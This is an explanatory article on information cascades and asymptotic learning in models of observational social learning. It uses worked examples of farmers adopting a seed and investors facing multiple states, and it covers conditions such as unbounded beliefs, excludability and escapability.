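# When people who learn from one another reach the truth: conditions for asymptotic learning in models of observational social learning

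## The basic model and what it means to learn the truth

Observational social learning is forming a judgement partly from what others have chosen or said. Diners pick the busier of two restaurants they don't know, and physicians take up a treatment because colleagues use it. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), cites transplant patients who refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had turned them down. Copying is often sensible, since other people's choices reveal part of what they know. But a choice that merely copies others reveals nothing new. A group in which nearly everyone copies can therefore stay wrong permanently, even though its members together hold more than enough evidence to be right. Since the early 1990s, economists have tried to work out when groups stay wrong and when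 they reach the truth.

Two papers, written independently and published in 1992, started this work. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, begins with a hundred people choosing in turn between neighbouring restaurants A and B. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each person also has one private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B and one favours A, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person infers that hint, which cancels their own hint for B. That leaves the initial 51% for A, so they go to A too. Since the second person would have gone to A with either hint, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the second. All hundred eat at A, although nobody has reasoned badly and the pooled hints make it practically certain that B is better. If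 the second person had followed their own hint, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after.

### The set-up

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), the other founding paper, contains the version of the model that most later work builds on. As an example, suppose farmers are deciding whether to plant a new kind of seed, which at the start is equally likely to be good or bad. The seed's quality, which the farmers don't know, is called the state. The farmers, called agents, decide one after another in a fixed order, and each chooses once whether to adopt or reject the seed. The correct choice is to adopt a good seed and reject a bad one.

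Before deciding, each agent gets a private signal, which is evidence that no one else sees. In the simplest case, the signal is either "good" or "bad" and is right with some probability above one half. The signals are independent given the state, which means that once the quality of the seed is fixed, one farmer getting misleading evidence doesn't change the chance that another does. Each agent sees every earlier action, in order, but none of the earlier signals.

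All agents want the same thing, reason correctly, and know that the others do. They gain nothing from agreement itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues list the usual explanations of uniform behaviour (penalties for deviants, gains from using what everyone else uses, and a preference for conformity) and exclude them all, so any conformity in the model comes from inference alone. Much of the later literature changes one of these assumptions to see whether the group does better or worse.

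Banerjee's formal model differs from the restaurant story in that the options form a continuous line, only one of them has a positive payoff, even options close to it yield nothing, and some agents have no signal. However large the population, the probability that nobody picks the right option stays positive. If the agents could not observe one another, somebody in a large enough population would be sure to find it.

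### Odds, private belief and public belief

Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one state than under the other. If signals are right 70% of the time, a "good" signal is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times more probable when the seed is good than when it is bad. If the odds start even, one "good" signal raises them to 7 to 3, a probability of 70%, and two raise them to 49 to 9, about 84%. A "good" signal followed by a "bad" one returns the odds to even.

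An agent's private belief is the probability the agent would assign to a state after seeing only the private signal, starting from even odds. In this example, the private belief that the seed is good is either 0.7 or 0.3. The public belief is the probability an outside observer would assign after seeing all the actions so far but none of the signals. To decide, an agent multiplies the public odds that the seed is good by the likelihood ratio of the private signal, and adopts the seed if the result is above one. Theorists usually write this rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. The public belief contains all the useful information in the history, so an agent who knows it doesn't need to know the individual actions.

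An observer updates the public belief after each action by the same rule, comparing how probable the action was under each state. If it was equally probable under both, the likelihood ratio is one and the public belief does not change.

### A worked case with signals of accuracy 0.7

Suppose the seed is good, each signal is correct with probability 0.7, and an indifferent agent decides by tossing a fair coin. The first agent follows their signal, so if they adopt the seed, later agents can infer that the signal was "good", and the public belief that the seed is good rises to 0.7.

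A second agent with a "good" signal then adopts as well. With a "bad" signal, the odds are 7/3 × 3/7 = 1, an exact tie, and a coin toss decides. The second agent therefore adopts with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 if the seed is good and 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65 if it is bad. The second adoption has a likelihood ratio of only 0.85/0.65, or about 1.31, compared with 2.33 for the first, because the second may have been decided by a coin toss. After both adoptions, the public odds that the seed is good are about 3.05 to 1.

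If the third agent gets a "bad" signal, the odds are 3.05 × 3/7, again about 1.31, so the agent adopts. A "good" signal makes the odds higher still, so the agent adopts in either case. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's action and also adopts whatever its own signal is. This is an information cascade, in which agents act the same way regardless of their private signals, so their actions reveal nothing about those signals.

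| First two actions | Probability, if the seed is good | Public belief that it is good | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt, adopt | 0.595 | 0.753 | Adopts regardless of signal |
| One of each | 0.21 | 0.5 | Follows the signal |
| Reject, reject | 0.195 | 0.247 | Rejects regardless of signal |

When the first two agents disagree, the public belief returns to one half and the third agent is in the same position as the first. The chance that no cascade has begun is multiplied by 0.21 with each further pair, falling to about 4% after four agents and one in 2,400 after ten. The group eventually enters a correct cascade with probability 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 75%.

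A farmer with no neighbours to watch would be right 70% of the time, so the whole history of everyone's choices, however long, adds about five percentage points. If agents could see one another's signals, a simple majority of 25 signals would be right about 98% of the time, and this probability would go to one as the number of signals grew. Bikhchandani and colleagues show in the survey that watching actions alone always closes less than half of the gap between the accuracy of one signal and certainty. When one signal is right 70% of the time, it closes less than a fifth of the gap.

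Some of the error comes from the coin flip. If indifferent agents always followed their own signals, two matching actions would reveal two matching signals, and the group would settle on the right action with probability 0.49/0.58, or about 84%. This small change to the tie-breaking rule helps, but the group would still be wrong almost one time in six, even with unlimited evidence among its members.

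Outside information can also easily break a cascade. Even after a million farmers have adopted, the public odds that the seed is good are still 3.05 to 1, as they were after the first two. Suppose a published trial now reports that the seed is bad, and everyone knows that such trials are right only 57% of the time. This is weaker evidence than any single farmer's signal, but it lowers the public odds to about 2.3 to 1, low enough for a farmer with a "bad" signal to reject. Farmers' choices then depend on their own signals again. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, this fragility distinguishes cascades from conformity enforced by penalties, which becomes harder to break as more people join.

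### Why the public belief settles, and where

In the worked case the public belief stops changing after a few agents. In richer versions of the model it may keep changing forever, but it must still converge to some value because it is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. After one adoption, the public belief is 0.7. To an observer who does not know the state, the next agent will adopt with probability 0.79, which raises the belief to 0.753, and reject with probability 0.21, which lowers it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of these two beliefs is 0.7. The expected change is zero because an observer who expected their belief to rise would already have reason to raise it.

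A betting argument shows why the public belief cannot swing back and forth indefinitely. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the seed is good, and its price always equals the public belief. Because the price is a martingale, no trading plan makes money on average. Suppose a trader buys a ticket whenever the price falls below 0.4 and sells it when the price rises above 0.6. Each round trip earns at least 0.2, and the trader can lose at most 0.4 on a last ticket that is never sold. If the price had a positive probability of swinging between those levels forever, the plan's expected profit would grow without limit, which contradicts the fact that no plan makes money on average. The same argument applies to any other pair of levels, so the price must settle.

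The public belief need not settle on the truth. The value it approaches depends on what the early signals happen to be, and in the worked case it is 0.753 in some runs and 0.247 in others. The probability that it converges to certainty in the false state is zero. This is because the observer is well calibrated, so in the runs where the public belief reaches 0.99, that belief is right 99 times in 100. A rational group that fails to learn therefore gets stuck at a moderate degree of confidence. In the worked case, the public belief after two adoptions is 0.753, and the remaining 0.247 is the probability that the crowd is adopting a bad seed.

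### Herds with and without cascades

Agents are in a herd if, from some point on, they all take the same action. An information cascade is defined instead by what agents' actions reveal. In the basic model a cascade always produces a herd. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) showed that a herd can also form without a cascade, although the early papers had made it natural to think that herds need cascades.

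The dictionary article *Observational Learning*, which sets out their theory, has an example in which private beliefs can lie anywhere between one third and two thirds, so the strongest possible signal has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and every agent so far has adopted, the public belief climbs from 0.5 to 0.583, then 0.623, 0.643, 0.654 and 0.660. It approaches two thirds, the level at which no private signal could outweigh it, but never reaches it, so there is no cascade. After five adoptions, a sixth agent with a strong enough contrary signal would still reject, though if the seed is good, the chance of rejection falls from 42% for the first agent to 1.4% for the sixth.

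A herd still forms. A rejection when the public belief is 0.660 would be so surprising, and so clearly the result of a strong signal, that it would lower the belief to just under one half. The public belief must converge, and it could not if such rejections kept occurring, so they eventually stop. The belief approaches either two thirds or one third, and the herd takes the wrong action one time in three. This is called a limit cascade, in which actions reveal less and less and the public belief stays short of certainty, although learning never stops completely.

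Researchers disagree about how much the difference matters. *Observational Learning* treats true cascades as rare, the result of signals that take only a few discrete values, and shows that they do not arise with most familiar continuous distributions. In the survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues answer in effect that real evidence often does take only a few values (a friend says the film is worth seeing, or isn't) and that the practical result is nearly the same. The survey seems right where reaching the truth is concerned, because a wrong herd lasts as long in a limit cascade as in a true one, and someone watching only the actions could not tell the two apart.

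### What counts as learning

Asymptotic learning means that the probability that an agent takes the correct action tends to one as the sequence grows. When there are two states and agents want to match their action to the state, this is equivalent to the public belief converging to certainty in the true state. It is also equivalent to all agents acting correctly from some point on, with probability one. The farmers with signals of accuracy 0.7 do not learn asymptotically, because their probability of being right levels off at about 0.75. They would if they could see one another's signals. A group could learn asymptotically and still make a very large number of mistakes along the way. Smith and Sørensen proved that, with two states, whether a group learns asymptotically depends on how strong the strongest private signals can be.

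With more than two states, people can learn the right action without learning the state. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, describes speculators facing a share that is undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued. They should buy if it is undervalued, because the price will recover, and also if it is overvalued, because they can ride the bubble. If it is fairly valued, they should leave it alone. A group that has ruled out fair value therefore knows it should buy, even if it never learns whether the share is undervalued or overvalued.

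Theorists call this weaker achievement adequate learning, meaning that the expected payoff of later agents approaches what they would get if they knew the state. Kartik, Lee and colleagues (2021) use this standard for problems with many states in *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*. They point out that the distinction doesn't matter when each state has its own best action, as in the farmers' choice of seed.

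## How strong private evidence must be: bounded and unbounded private beliefs

The farmers in the worked case get stuck because their signals are all weak, with likelihood ratios of at most 2.33. Private beliefs are bounded when there is a ceiling like this on the likelihood ratio of any one private signal, and unbounded when there is no ceiling in either direction. If beliefs are unbounded, the next agent always has some chance, though perhaps a tiny one, of getting a signal strong enough to outweigh the public odds, however lopsided they become.

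Smith and Sørensen proved that in the basic model, with two states, finitely many actions and agents who all have the same preferences, asymptotic learning occurs if and only if private beliefs are unbounded.

Private beliefs are bounded if there is a ceiling on the strength of the evidence, whatever scale the evidence is measured on. Suppose a soil test gives readings that average +1 if the seed is good and −1 if it is bad, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. A reading of 1 then has a likelihood ratio of about 7 and a reading of 3 has one of about 400. The ratio keeps growing without limit as readings rise, so private beliefs are unbounded. If signals can take only finitely many values, one value must be the strongest. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that private beliefs are then unbounded only if some values amount to proof.

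The strength of private evidence can also be bounded on one side only. If evidence for the seed can be arbitrarily strong but evidence against it cannot, farmers may adopt a bad seed forever, but they will never reject a good one forever.

### Why a ceiling stops learning

Call the ceiling K, and suppose that it is the same in both directions, that the odds start even, and that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Once the public odds in favour of the seed exceed K, even a person who receives the strongest contrary signal still has odds above one. A cascade then begins and the public odds stop changing, so they can't climb to infinity, as certainty would require.

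The odds also can't exceed K². The last informative action must have happened while the odds were at or below K, and a single action can't be stronger evidence than the strongest signal behind it, so it can multiply the odds by at most K. In the later version of their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the two-signal principle, because the public belief is never stronger than two of the strongest possible signals.

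In the long run, then, the public odds in favour of the herd's action lie between K and K². For signals of accuracy 0.7, the herd is right between 70% and 84% of the time. It is right 75% of the time if indifferent farmers toss coins, and 84% if they follow their own signals. If K is 10, the range is 91% to 99%, and if K is 1,000, the herd is wrong less than one time in a thousand. Any ceiling therefore prevents asymptotic learning, although it makes little practical difference if it is high enough.

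### A bounded case

Replacing a signal that can only be "good" or "bad" with a continuous one does not necessarily remove the inefficiency. In *Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen object to a 2008 claim by the founders of the cascade model that continuous signals leave it in place. Whether they do depends on whether there is a ceiling on the strength of private evidence, as two continuous examples show.

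In the first, each farmer's test gives a score s between 0 and 1. If the seed is bad, all scores are equally likely. If it is good, the density of scores is ½ + s, so high scores are more common than low ones. The likelihood ratio of a score is also ½ + s, so the best possible score multiplies the odds that the seed is good by 1.5, and the worst halves them.

At public odds x, a farmer adopts if x(½ + s) is above one, which means that s is above a threshold t = 1/x − ½. If the seed is bad, this happens with probability 1 − t. If it is good, integrating the density from t to 1 gives (1 − t)(1 + t/2). An adoption therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 + t/2, and multiplying the old odds by it gives

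new odds after an adoption = 0.75x + 0.5

The same steps for a rejection, whose likelihood ratio is (1 + t)/2, give

new odds after a rejection = 0.25x + 0.5

Starting from even odds, successive adoptions raise the odds x to 1.25, 1.44, 1.58 and 1.68. Each adoption closes a quarter of the remaining distance to 2, so the odds approach 2 without reaching it. Successive rejections move the odds towards 2/3 in the same way. This is a limit cascade, and the public belief must eventually approach one of these two limits.

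Odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 2/3 that the seed is good, and odds of 2/3 correspond to 2/5. By the martingale property, the expected final belief must equal the initial ½, so the group ends up adopting with probability 3/8 and rejecting with probability 5/8. A herd of adopters is wrong one time in three and a herd of rejecters two times in five, so the overall chance of a wrong herd is 3/8 × 1/3 + 5/8 × 2/5, or 37.5%. A farmer who used only their own score would be wrong 43.75% of the time, so watching an unlimited number of others removes about a seventh of the mistakes.

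### Why learning can't stop halfway without a ceiling

Now suppose that private beliefs are unbounded but the public odds still settle at some moderate value, say 9 to 1 in favour of the seed. A farmer who rejects the seed at those odds must have a signal that is at least nine times more probable if the seed is bad than if it is good. Such signals exist when private beliefs are unbounded, so each farmer has some fixed chance of rejecting, and that chance is at least nine times higher if the seed is bad.

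With the odds staying near 9 to 1, the endless series of farmers' choices would then stay about equally informative, and an observer could eventually learn the state from the frequency of rejections. But then the odds would not have settled at 9 to 1. The same contradiction arises at any other odds short of certainty.

The public belief must converge, and it can't converge to certainty in the false state. Since every moderate value has also been ruled out, it must converge to certainty in the true state. The argument requires agents to have the same preferences, because when preferences differ, each action can be equally frequent in both states. With more than two states, the condition has to change.

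### An unbounded case and the overturning principle

In the second example, a farmer's private belief q that the seed is good can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Its density is 2q if the seed is good and 2(1 − q) if the seed is bad. The likelihood ratio of a signal is q/(1 − q), which can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to zero.

At public odds x, a farmer adopts if q is above c = 1/(1 + x), which happens with probability 1 − c² if the seed is good and (1 − c)² if it is bad. The ratio of these probabilities is (x + 2)/x, so an adoption raises the odds from x to x + 2. A farmer rejects with probability c² if the seed is good and c(2 − c) if it is bad, so a rejection lowers the odds to x/(1 + 2x), which is below one half however large x was.

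| Adoptions in a row | Bounded case: odds | After one rejection | Unbounded case: odds | After one rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 11 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 0.99 | 21 | 0.49 |
| 100 | just under 2 | just under 1 | 201 | 0.499 |

In the unbounded case, if a hundred farmers adopt and the next one rejects, the public belief then favours rejection. This follows from the overturning principle, under which one agent who departs from a long run of identical actions shifts the public belief in favour of that agent's action. The dissenter has seen everything the public has seen and one private signal more, so if that was enough to make them reject, a successor with no evidence of their own should reject too. The principle holds for any distribution of signals in the basic model, including the bounded case shown in the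 table. The bounded and unbounded cases differ in whether a dissenter is certain to appear when the crowd is wrong.

The principle requires people to place a lot of trust in one another's decisions. In *Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen question whether one deviator could change the course of a herd of a million, and acknowledge that laboratory experiments cast doubt on the principle. A successor might reasonably suspect that the dissenter was careless or eccentric. If everybody knows that 10% of farmers always adopt and another 10% always reject, whatever their evidence, then in the unbounded example a rejection when the odds are 201 to 1 lowers them only to about 186 to 1.

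The other farmers still learn asymptotically after this change. The eccentrics add the same number of rejections in both states, so the difference in frequency that observers learn from remains. Reversing a wrong crowd takes more dissenters, but they keep arriving. The theorem therefore doesn't require that a single dissenter be able to reverse the crowd, as one can in the simplest version of the model.

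### How a herd can be certain when anyone might leave it

In both examples every farmer has some chance of going against the crowd, but with probability one, from some point on they all do the same thing. Whether a run of identical actions can last forever depends on how fast the chance that the next farmer breaks it shrinks. If these chances add up to a finite total over successive farmers, there is a positive probability that nobody ever breaks the run, whereas if the total is infinite, somebody does with probability one.

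In the unbounded case, if the seed is good and the first n farmers have all adopted, the next farmer rejects with probability 1/(2n + 2)². This is 25% for the first farmer, 6% for the second and 3% for the third. These probabilities have a finite sum, and the probability that every farmer adopts is 2/π, or about 64%. If the seed is bad, the probability of rejecting after n adoptions is much larger, close to 1/(n + 1). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a run of wrong adoptions always ends. The run can be long, however. If the first farmer wrongly adopts, there is about a 1.3% chance that the first hundred farmers all adopt.

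If a farmer rejects a good seed, the run of rejections that follows must end with an adoption, which puts the odds above 2. From there, the probability that nobody ever rejects again is more than 78%. Because this is true after every such run, the farmers settle on adopting after finitely many reversals. If the seed is bad, they settle on rejecting for the same reason.

In the bounded case, the chance that the next farmer breaks from a wrong crowd shrinks too fast to guarantee that anyone ever will. If the seed is bad and everyone so far has adopted it, the chance that the next farmer rejects it falls from 50% for the first farmer to 30% for the second and 20% for the third, and eventually shrinks by a quarter with each farmer. The sum of these chances is finite, so it is possible that no farmer ever rejects the seed. This happens about 17% of the time when the seed is bad, even though each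 farmer has some chance of rejecting it.

### Can anyone tell whether private beliefs are bounded?

No data could show whether the theorem's condition holds. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that extremely rare, highly informative signals can't be distinguished empirically from signals that don't exist, so which assumption a theorist makes is largely a matter of convenience.

Whether private beliefs are bounded or unbounded can make little difference to what a real group will do. Suppose each farmer with a signal of accuracy 0.7 also has a one-in-a-million chance of finding conclusive proof. Private beliefs are now unbounded in the relevant sense, so a wrong cascade will end when somebody finds the proof, and asymptotic learning occurs. But among a thousand farmers, the chance that anyone finds it is only 0.1%, so the group will be wrong about a quarter of the time, just like a group in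 which proof is impossible. A wrong cascade would last for about a million farmers on average.

The condition is still informative. The proof shows that a mistaken crowd is corrected when someone gets evidence strong enough to outweigh everything the crowd appears to know, and others see them act on it. Researchers can investigate how often this happens over a given number of decisions, even if they can't investigate the extreme tail of a distribution. The K-to-K² range supports the same conclusion, because the long-run error shrinks steadily as the strongest available evidence gets stronger, with no sudden change when the bound is removed. For a real group, the useful questions are how strong a piece of evidence someone is likely to come across in time, and whether that person would act on it where others can see.

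### When signals are correlated

The theorem assumes that signals are independent given the state. Investors who read the same newsletter, or farmers who rely on the same seed merchant, don't have independent evidence. If everyone has the same signal, the group can never know more than its first member did, even if private beliefs are unbounded.

Awaya and Krishna (2026), in *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, study the cases between independence and this extreme. Their signals take two values, so private beliefs are bounded and the group sometimes ends in a wrong herd. Each agent's signal copies the previous agent's with a fixed probability and is otherwise a fresh draw. As the chance of copying increases toward one, the probability of a wrong herd alternates between rising smoothly and dropping suddenly, infinitely many times.

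In their main example, the seed initially has a 60% chance of being good and signals are right 70% of the time. With independent signals, their formula gives a wrong herd 22% of the time. This figure is about 25% when the chance of copying is just below one third, but it drops back to 22% just above one third. The drop comes from the third farmer's decision after two rejections. The second rejection may only repeat the first farmer's evidence, and the more likely that is, the less the two rejections should count together. Once the chance of copying passes one third, they no longer outweigh a "good" signal of the third farmer's own, so the third farmer follows the signal and reveals it to everyone who comes later.

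A little correlation between signals can make a wrong herd less likely. In the same example, if signals are right only 61% of the time, a wrong herd forms 32% of the time with independent signals and 30% of the time with a 5% chance of copying. Awaya and Krishna also show that any finite sequence of actions is consistent with rational behaviour for some degree of correlation. For example, a farmer may adopt after watching ten others reject because she realises that the ten rejections rest on very little evidence.

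### When nobody knows whether the signals mean anything

In the models so far, everyone knows how reliable the signals are. In *Learning About Informativeness*, Huang (2026) instead assumes that all signals come from one source, which is either informative about the state or pure noise, and that nobody knows which. If the source is informative, private beliefs are unbounded.

When the two states start out equally likely, the farmers lose nothing by treating their signals as informative, because if the signals are noise, both actions are equally good. They therefore behave as in the standard model, and if the source is informative, they all end up taking the correct action. But they may never become certain that it is correct, because noise might also have produced the unanimity they see.

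Whether noise can produce a lasting consensus depends on how often it generates extreme readings. Suppose the soil test has averages of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1, while a useless test gives readings that average 0. If the useless readings are more spread out than the informative ones, extreme values keep breaking up any consensus, and an observer who sees the farmers change their minds endlessly can infer that the test is worthless. If they are equally or less spread out, the farmers may settle on one action for good, and the observer can't be sure whether the test is informative. In Huang's simulations of a useless source, the observer's average belief that it was informative fell to about 0.3 after 60 agents when the noise was more spread out, but levelled off around 0.48 when the noise was less spread out.

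Uneven starting odds cause more serious trouble, because doubt about the source can limit how strong the evidence gets. Suppose there is an even chance that the test is useless, in which case its readings have a standard deviation of 3. A reading of 1.5 would have a likelihood ratio of 20 if the test were known to work, but the doubt reduces it to about 3.5. For a reading of 4, the ratio drops from nearly 3,000 to about 1.1, because so extreme a value almost certainly comes from a useless test. No reading has a ratio much above 3.5. If the farmers start out 80% confident that the seed is good, the odds are 4 to 1 and no single reading can reverse them. The first farmer adopts the seed whatever the reading, so the second learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. The group therefore never learns anything, even if the test works.

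Huang proves that whenever the starting odds are uneven, an observer may never become sure whether the source is informative, and the farmers may settle on the wrong action even when it is. The problem shrinks as the starting odds approach even. If the noise is also the more spread-out kind, the observer can reach any chosen level of accuracy with high probability, though certainty is never guaranteed.

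Doubt about other people's evidence can have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Chen in which agents know how good their own signals are but not how good their predecessors' were, and judge each option by its worst case. The worst case for leaving the crowd is that its members were very well informed, whereas the worst case for joining is only that the agent wastes their own noisy signal. Agents who reason this way can stay in a wrong cascade even when private beliefs are unbounded.

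## Questions with more than two possible answers

When there are two states, whether a group learns depends on whether private beliefs are unbounded. Unbounded beliefs still guarantee learning when there are three or more states, but few kinds of evidence produce them, because each state needs some signal that can, by itself, bring an agent arbitrarily close to certainty that it is the true state.

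Suppose the soil in a valley is dry, ordinary or wet. A test gives readings that average 1 in dry soil, 2 in ordinary soil and 3 in wet soil, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. A farmer who thinks the three soils equally likely and gets a reading of 6 is 97% sure that the soil is wet, and higher readings can bring this arbitrarily close to 100%. Very low readings do the same for dry soil, but no reading does so for ordinary soil. The best evidence for ordinary soil is a reading of exactly 2, which raises its probability only from 33% to 45%, because the other two soils also often give readings near 2.

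In *A General Analysis of Sequential Social Learning*, Arieli and Mueller-Frank (2021) proved that agents learn regardless of their payoffs if and only if signals are totally unbounded, meaning that for any set of states, the private belief that the true state is in the set can get arbitrarily close to zero and to one. The soil test doesn't meet this condition. But a group only has to learn what matters for its own payoffs. Kartik and colleagues argue that economists focused on evidence alone because they mostly studied models with two states, where learning under one set of payoffs requires the same evidence as learning under all of them.

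### Excludability

Kartik and colleagues propose a condition called excludability. For any two actions, some signal must be able to make an agent nearly sure that the first is better, and another must be able to make the agent nearly sure that the second is better. States in which the two are equally good don't count.

Suppose there is one kind of seed for each soil, and each seed yields 1 in its own soil and nothing elsewhere. The dry-soil seed beats the ordinary-soil seed only in dry soil and loses to it only in ordinary soil, since both fail in wet soil. Farmers comparing these two seeds need only evidence that separates dry soil from ordinary soil. A reading of s multiplies the odds of dry against ordinary soil by e^(1.5 − s), where e is about 2.72. This factor grows without limit as s falls and approaches zero as s rises. The other pairs work in the same way, so excludability holds even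 though no reading can make a farmer sure that the soil is ordinary. Arieli and Mueller-Frank had already shown that when payoffs depend only on matching the state, as they do here, agents learn if and only if signals can separate every pair of states.

The proof that excludability is enough resembles the two-state argument. The public belief must converge, and it can only settle at a value where no private signal would change anyone's choice. Suppose it settles where every farmer plants the wet-soil seed, but there is still some chance that the soil suits another seed better. By excludability, some readings would make a farmer nearly sure that the other seed beats the wet-soil seed. A farmer with such a reading would not plant the wet-soil seed, so the belief cannot have settled there. The argument only requires this farmer to choose a different seed, even if it isn't the right one. The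 result holds for any starting beliefs, and also when farmers see only some of their predecessors, as long as late farmers almost surely see someone recent.

### Reaching the right answer by elimination

Kartik and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state simulation. No early agent can choose the right action, whatever their signal, but the group rules out the wrong actions one by one until it reaches the right one.

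Suppose the soil is ordinary and the farmers initially think it is dry with probability 45%, ordinary with probability 10% and wet with probability 45%. Even a reading of 2 raises the probability of ordinary soil only to 15%, so the first farmer never plants the ordinary seed.

A farmer will plant the ordinary seed only if she thinks ordinary soil is more likely than dry soil and more likely than wet soil. A reading of s multiplies the odds of dry against ordinary soil by e^(1.5 − s) and the odds of wet against ordinary soil by e^(s − 2.5). Every reading therefore multiplies the product of these two odds by 1/e. Both odds must be below one after the reading, so their product must have been below e before it. At the start the product is 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20.3, so no reading can lead a farmer to plant the ordinary seed at that point.

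| Farmers' choices so far | Dry | Ordinary | Wet | Product of the two odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 10.0% | 45.0% | 20.3 |
| Wet-soil seed | 14.3% | 10.0% | 75.7% | 10.8 |
| Wet, dry | 64.0% | 16.0% | 20.0% | 5.0 |
| Wet, dry, wet | 17.0% | 21.0% | 62.0% | 2.4 |

When the first farmer plants the wet-soil seed, the product almost halves, because that choice is 3.15 times as probable in ordinary soil as in dry soil but only 1.68 times as probable in wet soil as in ordinary soil. With normal errors, every choice of an extreme seed counts more heavily against the opposite extreme than in favour of the matching one, so the product keeps falling even while all the farmers are choosing wrongly.

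After three such choices the product is below e, and the fourth farmer will plant the ordinary seed if the reading falls between 1.29 and 1.42. In ordinary soil the chance of such a reading is only 4%. If the fourth farmer does plant the ordinary seed, ordinary soil becomes the most probable of the three, at 35%, and the chance that the fifth farmer also plants the ordinary seed is 43%. If the fourth farmer plants an extreme seed instead, the product falls again and the range of readings that favour the ordinary seed widens.

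### States in order

When the states lie on a scale, as dry, ordinary and wet soil do, two simpler conditions together guarantee excludability. The first is that preferences are single-crossing, which means that for any two actions, the preference between them reverses at most once moving up the scale. A farmer choosing how much to irrigate probably has such preferences, because if light watering is better than heavy watering in one soil, it should also be better in any wetter soil.

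The second condition is that private beliefs are directionally unbounded, which means that for every point on the scale, some signal can make an agent nearly sure that the state lies above that point and another can make the agent nearly sure that it lies below. With single-crossing preferences, any two actions divide the scale at a single point. An agent who knows which side of that point the state is on knows which action is better, so no signal has to single out a state in the middle.

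Normal errors satisfy the second condition because very large errors are so rare. If the density of the errors instead fell by a factor of e for each unit of distance from the average, no reading could be more than e times as probable in one soil as in the next, and private beliefs would be bounded. For signals equal to the state plus random noise, Kartik and colleagues show that it is enough for the density of the noise to eventually fall faster than exp(−|s|^p) for some p greater than one, as the normal density does.

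### Investors who cannot rule out both extremes

Chen's speculators should buy a share unless it is fairly valued. A right purchase earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns nothing. Their preferences are not single-crossing, because as the share goes from undervalued to overvalued, buying is better than staying out, then worse, then better again.

An investor stays out only if fair value is more than 50% likely. Suppose a share is equally likely at the start to be undervalued, fairly valued or overvalued, and the investors' signals about these states have the same distribution as the soil readings for dry, ordinary and wet soil. Even the signal that most favours fair value makes it only 45% likely, so the first investor buys whatever the signal, and so does every later investor. The group is wrong whenever the share is fairly valued, which is a third of the time. Excludability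 fails because no signal can make an investor nearly sure that staying out is better than buying.

Kartik and colleagues proved that with two actions and finitely many states, a failure of excludability always leads to wrong herds from at least some starting beliefs. With three actions, such a failure may do no harm. Chen also lets the investors sell a small amount, which earns 2 if the share is overvalued and loses 2 otherwise. Starting from equal probabilities, the first investor now sells if the reading is above about 3.01 and buys otherwise. The chance of a sale is 50% if the share is overvalued, 16% if it is fairly valued and 2% if it is undervalued, so a purchase is evidence against overvaluation.

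After two purchases, the probabilities are 47% for undervalued, 37% for fairly valued and 16% for overvalued. The third investor can get a signal that raises the probability of fair value to 53%, and will then stay out. Chen proves that with the third action the group learns regardless of its starting beliefs, although the signals relevant to choosing between buying and staying out are the same as before.

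### Escapability

Chen explains the difference with a condition called escapability. For every action, signals must be able to make an agent nearly sure that the action is not the best one, even if they don't show which other action is better. When investors can sell, buying is best only if the share is undervalued, and very high readings rule out undervaluation. When investors can't sell, buying is best in both extreme states, and no reading rules out both states.

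Pairwise escapability is weaker. For every pair of states in which an action is the only best choice in the first but not best in the second, some signal must make the second state overwhelmingly more likely than the first. The signal can differ from pair to pair. The investors who can only buy or stay out satisfy this condition, since high readings separate fair value from undervaluation and low readings separate it from overvaluation.

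Wrong herds can form from some starting beliefs if escapability fails, and from all starting beliefs that give every state some chance if the pairwise condition fails. Chen shows the second case by keeping all three actions but replacing the normal noise with Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution in which large positive errors are much more common than large negative ones. Low readings can still come close to proving that the share is undervalued, but high readings can't come close to proving that it isn't. Even the highest readings are at most e times as probable under fair value as under undervaluation, and at most e² (about 7.4) times as probable under overvaluation as under undervaluation. If the public belief is 95% undervalued, 4% fairly valued and 1% overvalued, no reading lowers the 95% below about 84%, so everyone buys.

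Such a group can't avoid the problem by starting from different beliefs. When a share is undervalued, the group can learn only by becoming certain of this while nearly everyone is buying. But at any moment, an investor is at most e times as likely to break a run of purchases if the share is fairly valued as if it is undervalued. When the investors settle on buying an undervalued share, the chances that the next one breaks the run have a finite sum. The corresponding chances under fair value then have a finite sum too, so even an endless run of purchases can't rule out fair value.

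Escapability is necessary for learning from every starting belief, but it isn't sufficient in general, because agents who see evidence that an action is wrong may still have no better alternative. Chen proves that it is sufficient when three conditions hold: every state has a single best action, each action is best over an unbroken stretch of the scale, and higher signals always favour higher states. Under these conditions, a group either learns from every starting belief or risks herding on a wrong action from every starting belief that gives all states some chance.

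### When starting beliefs decide the outcome

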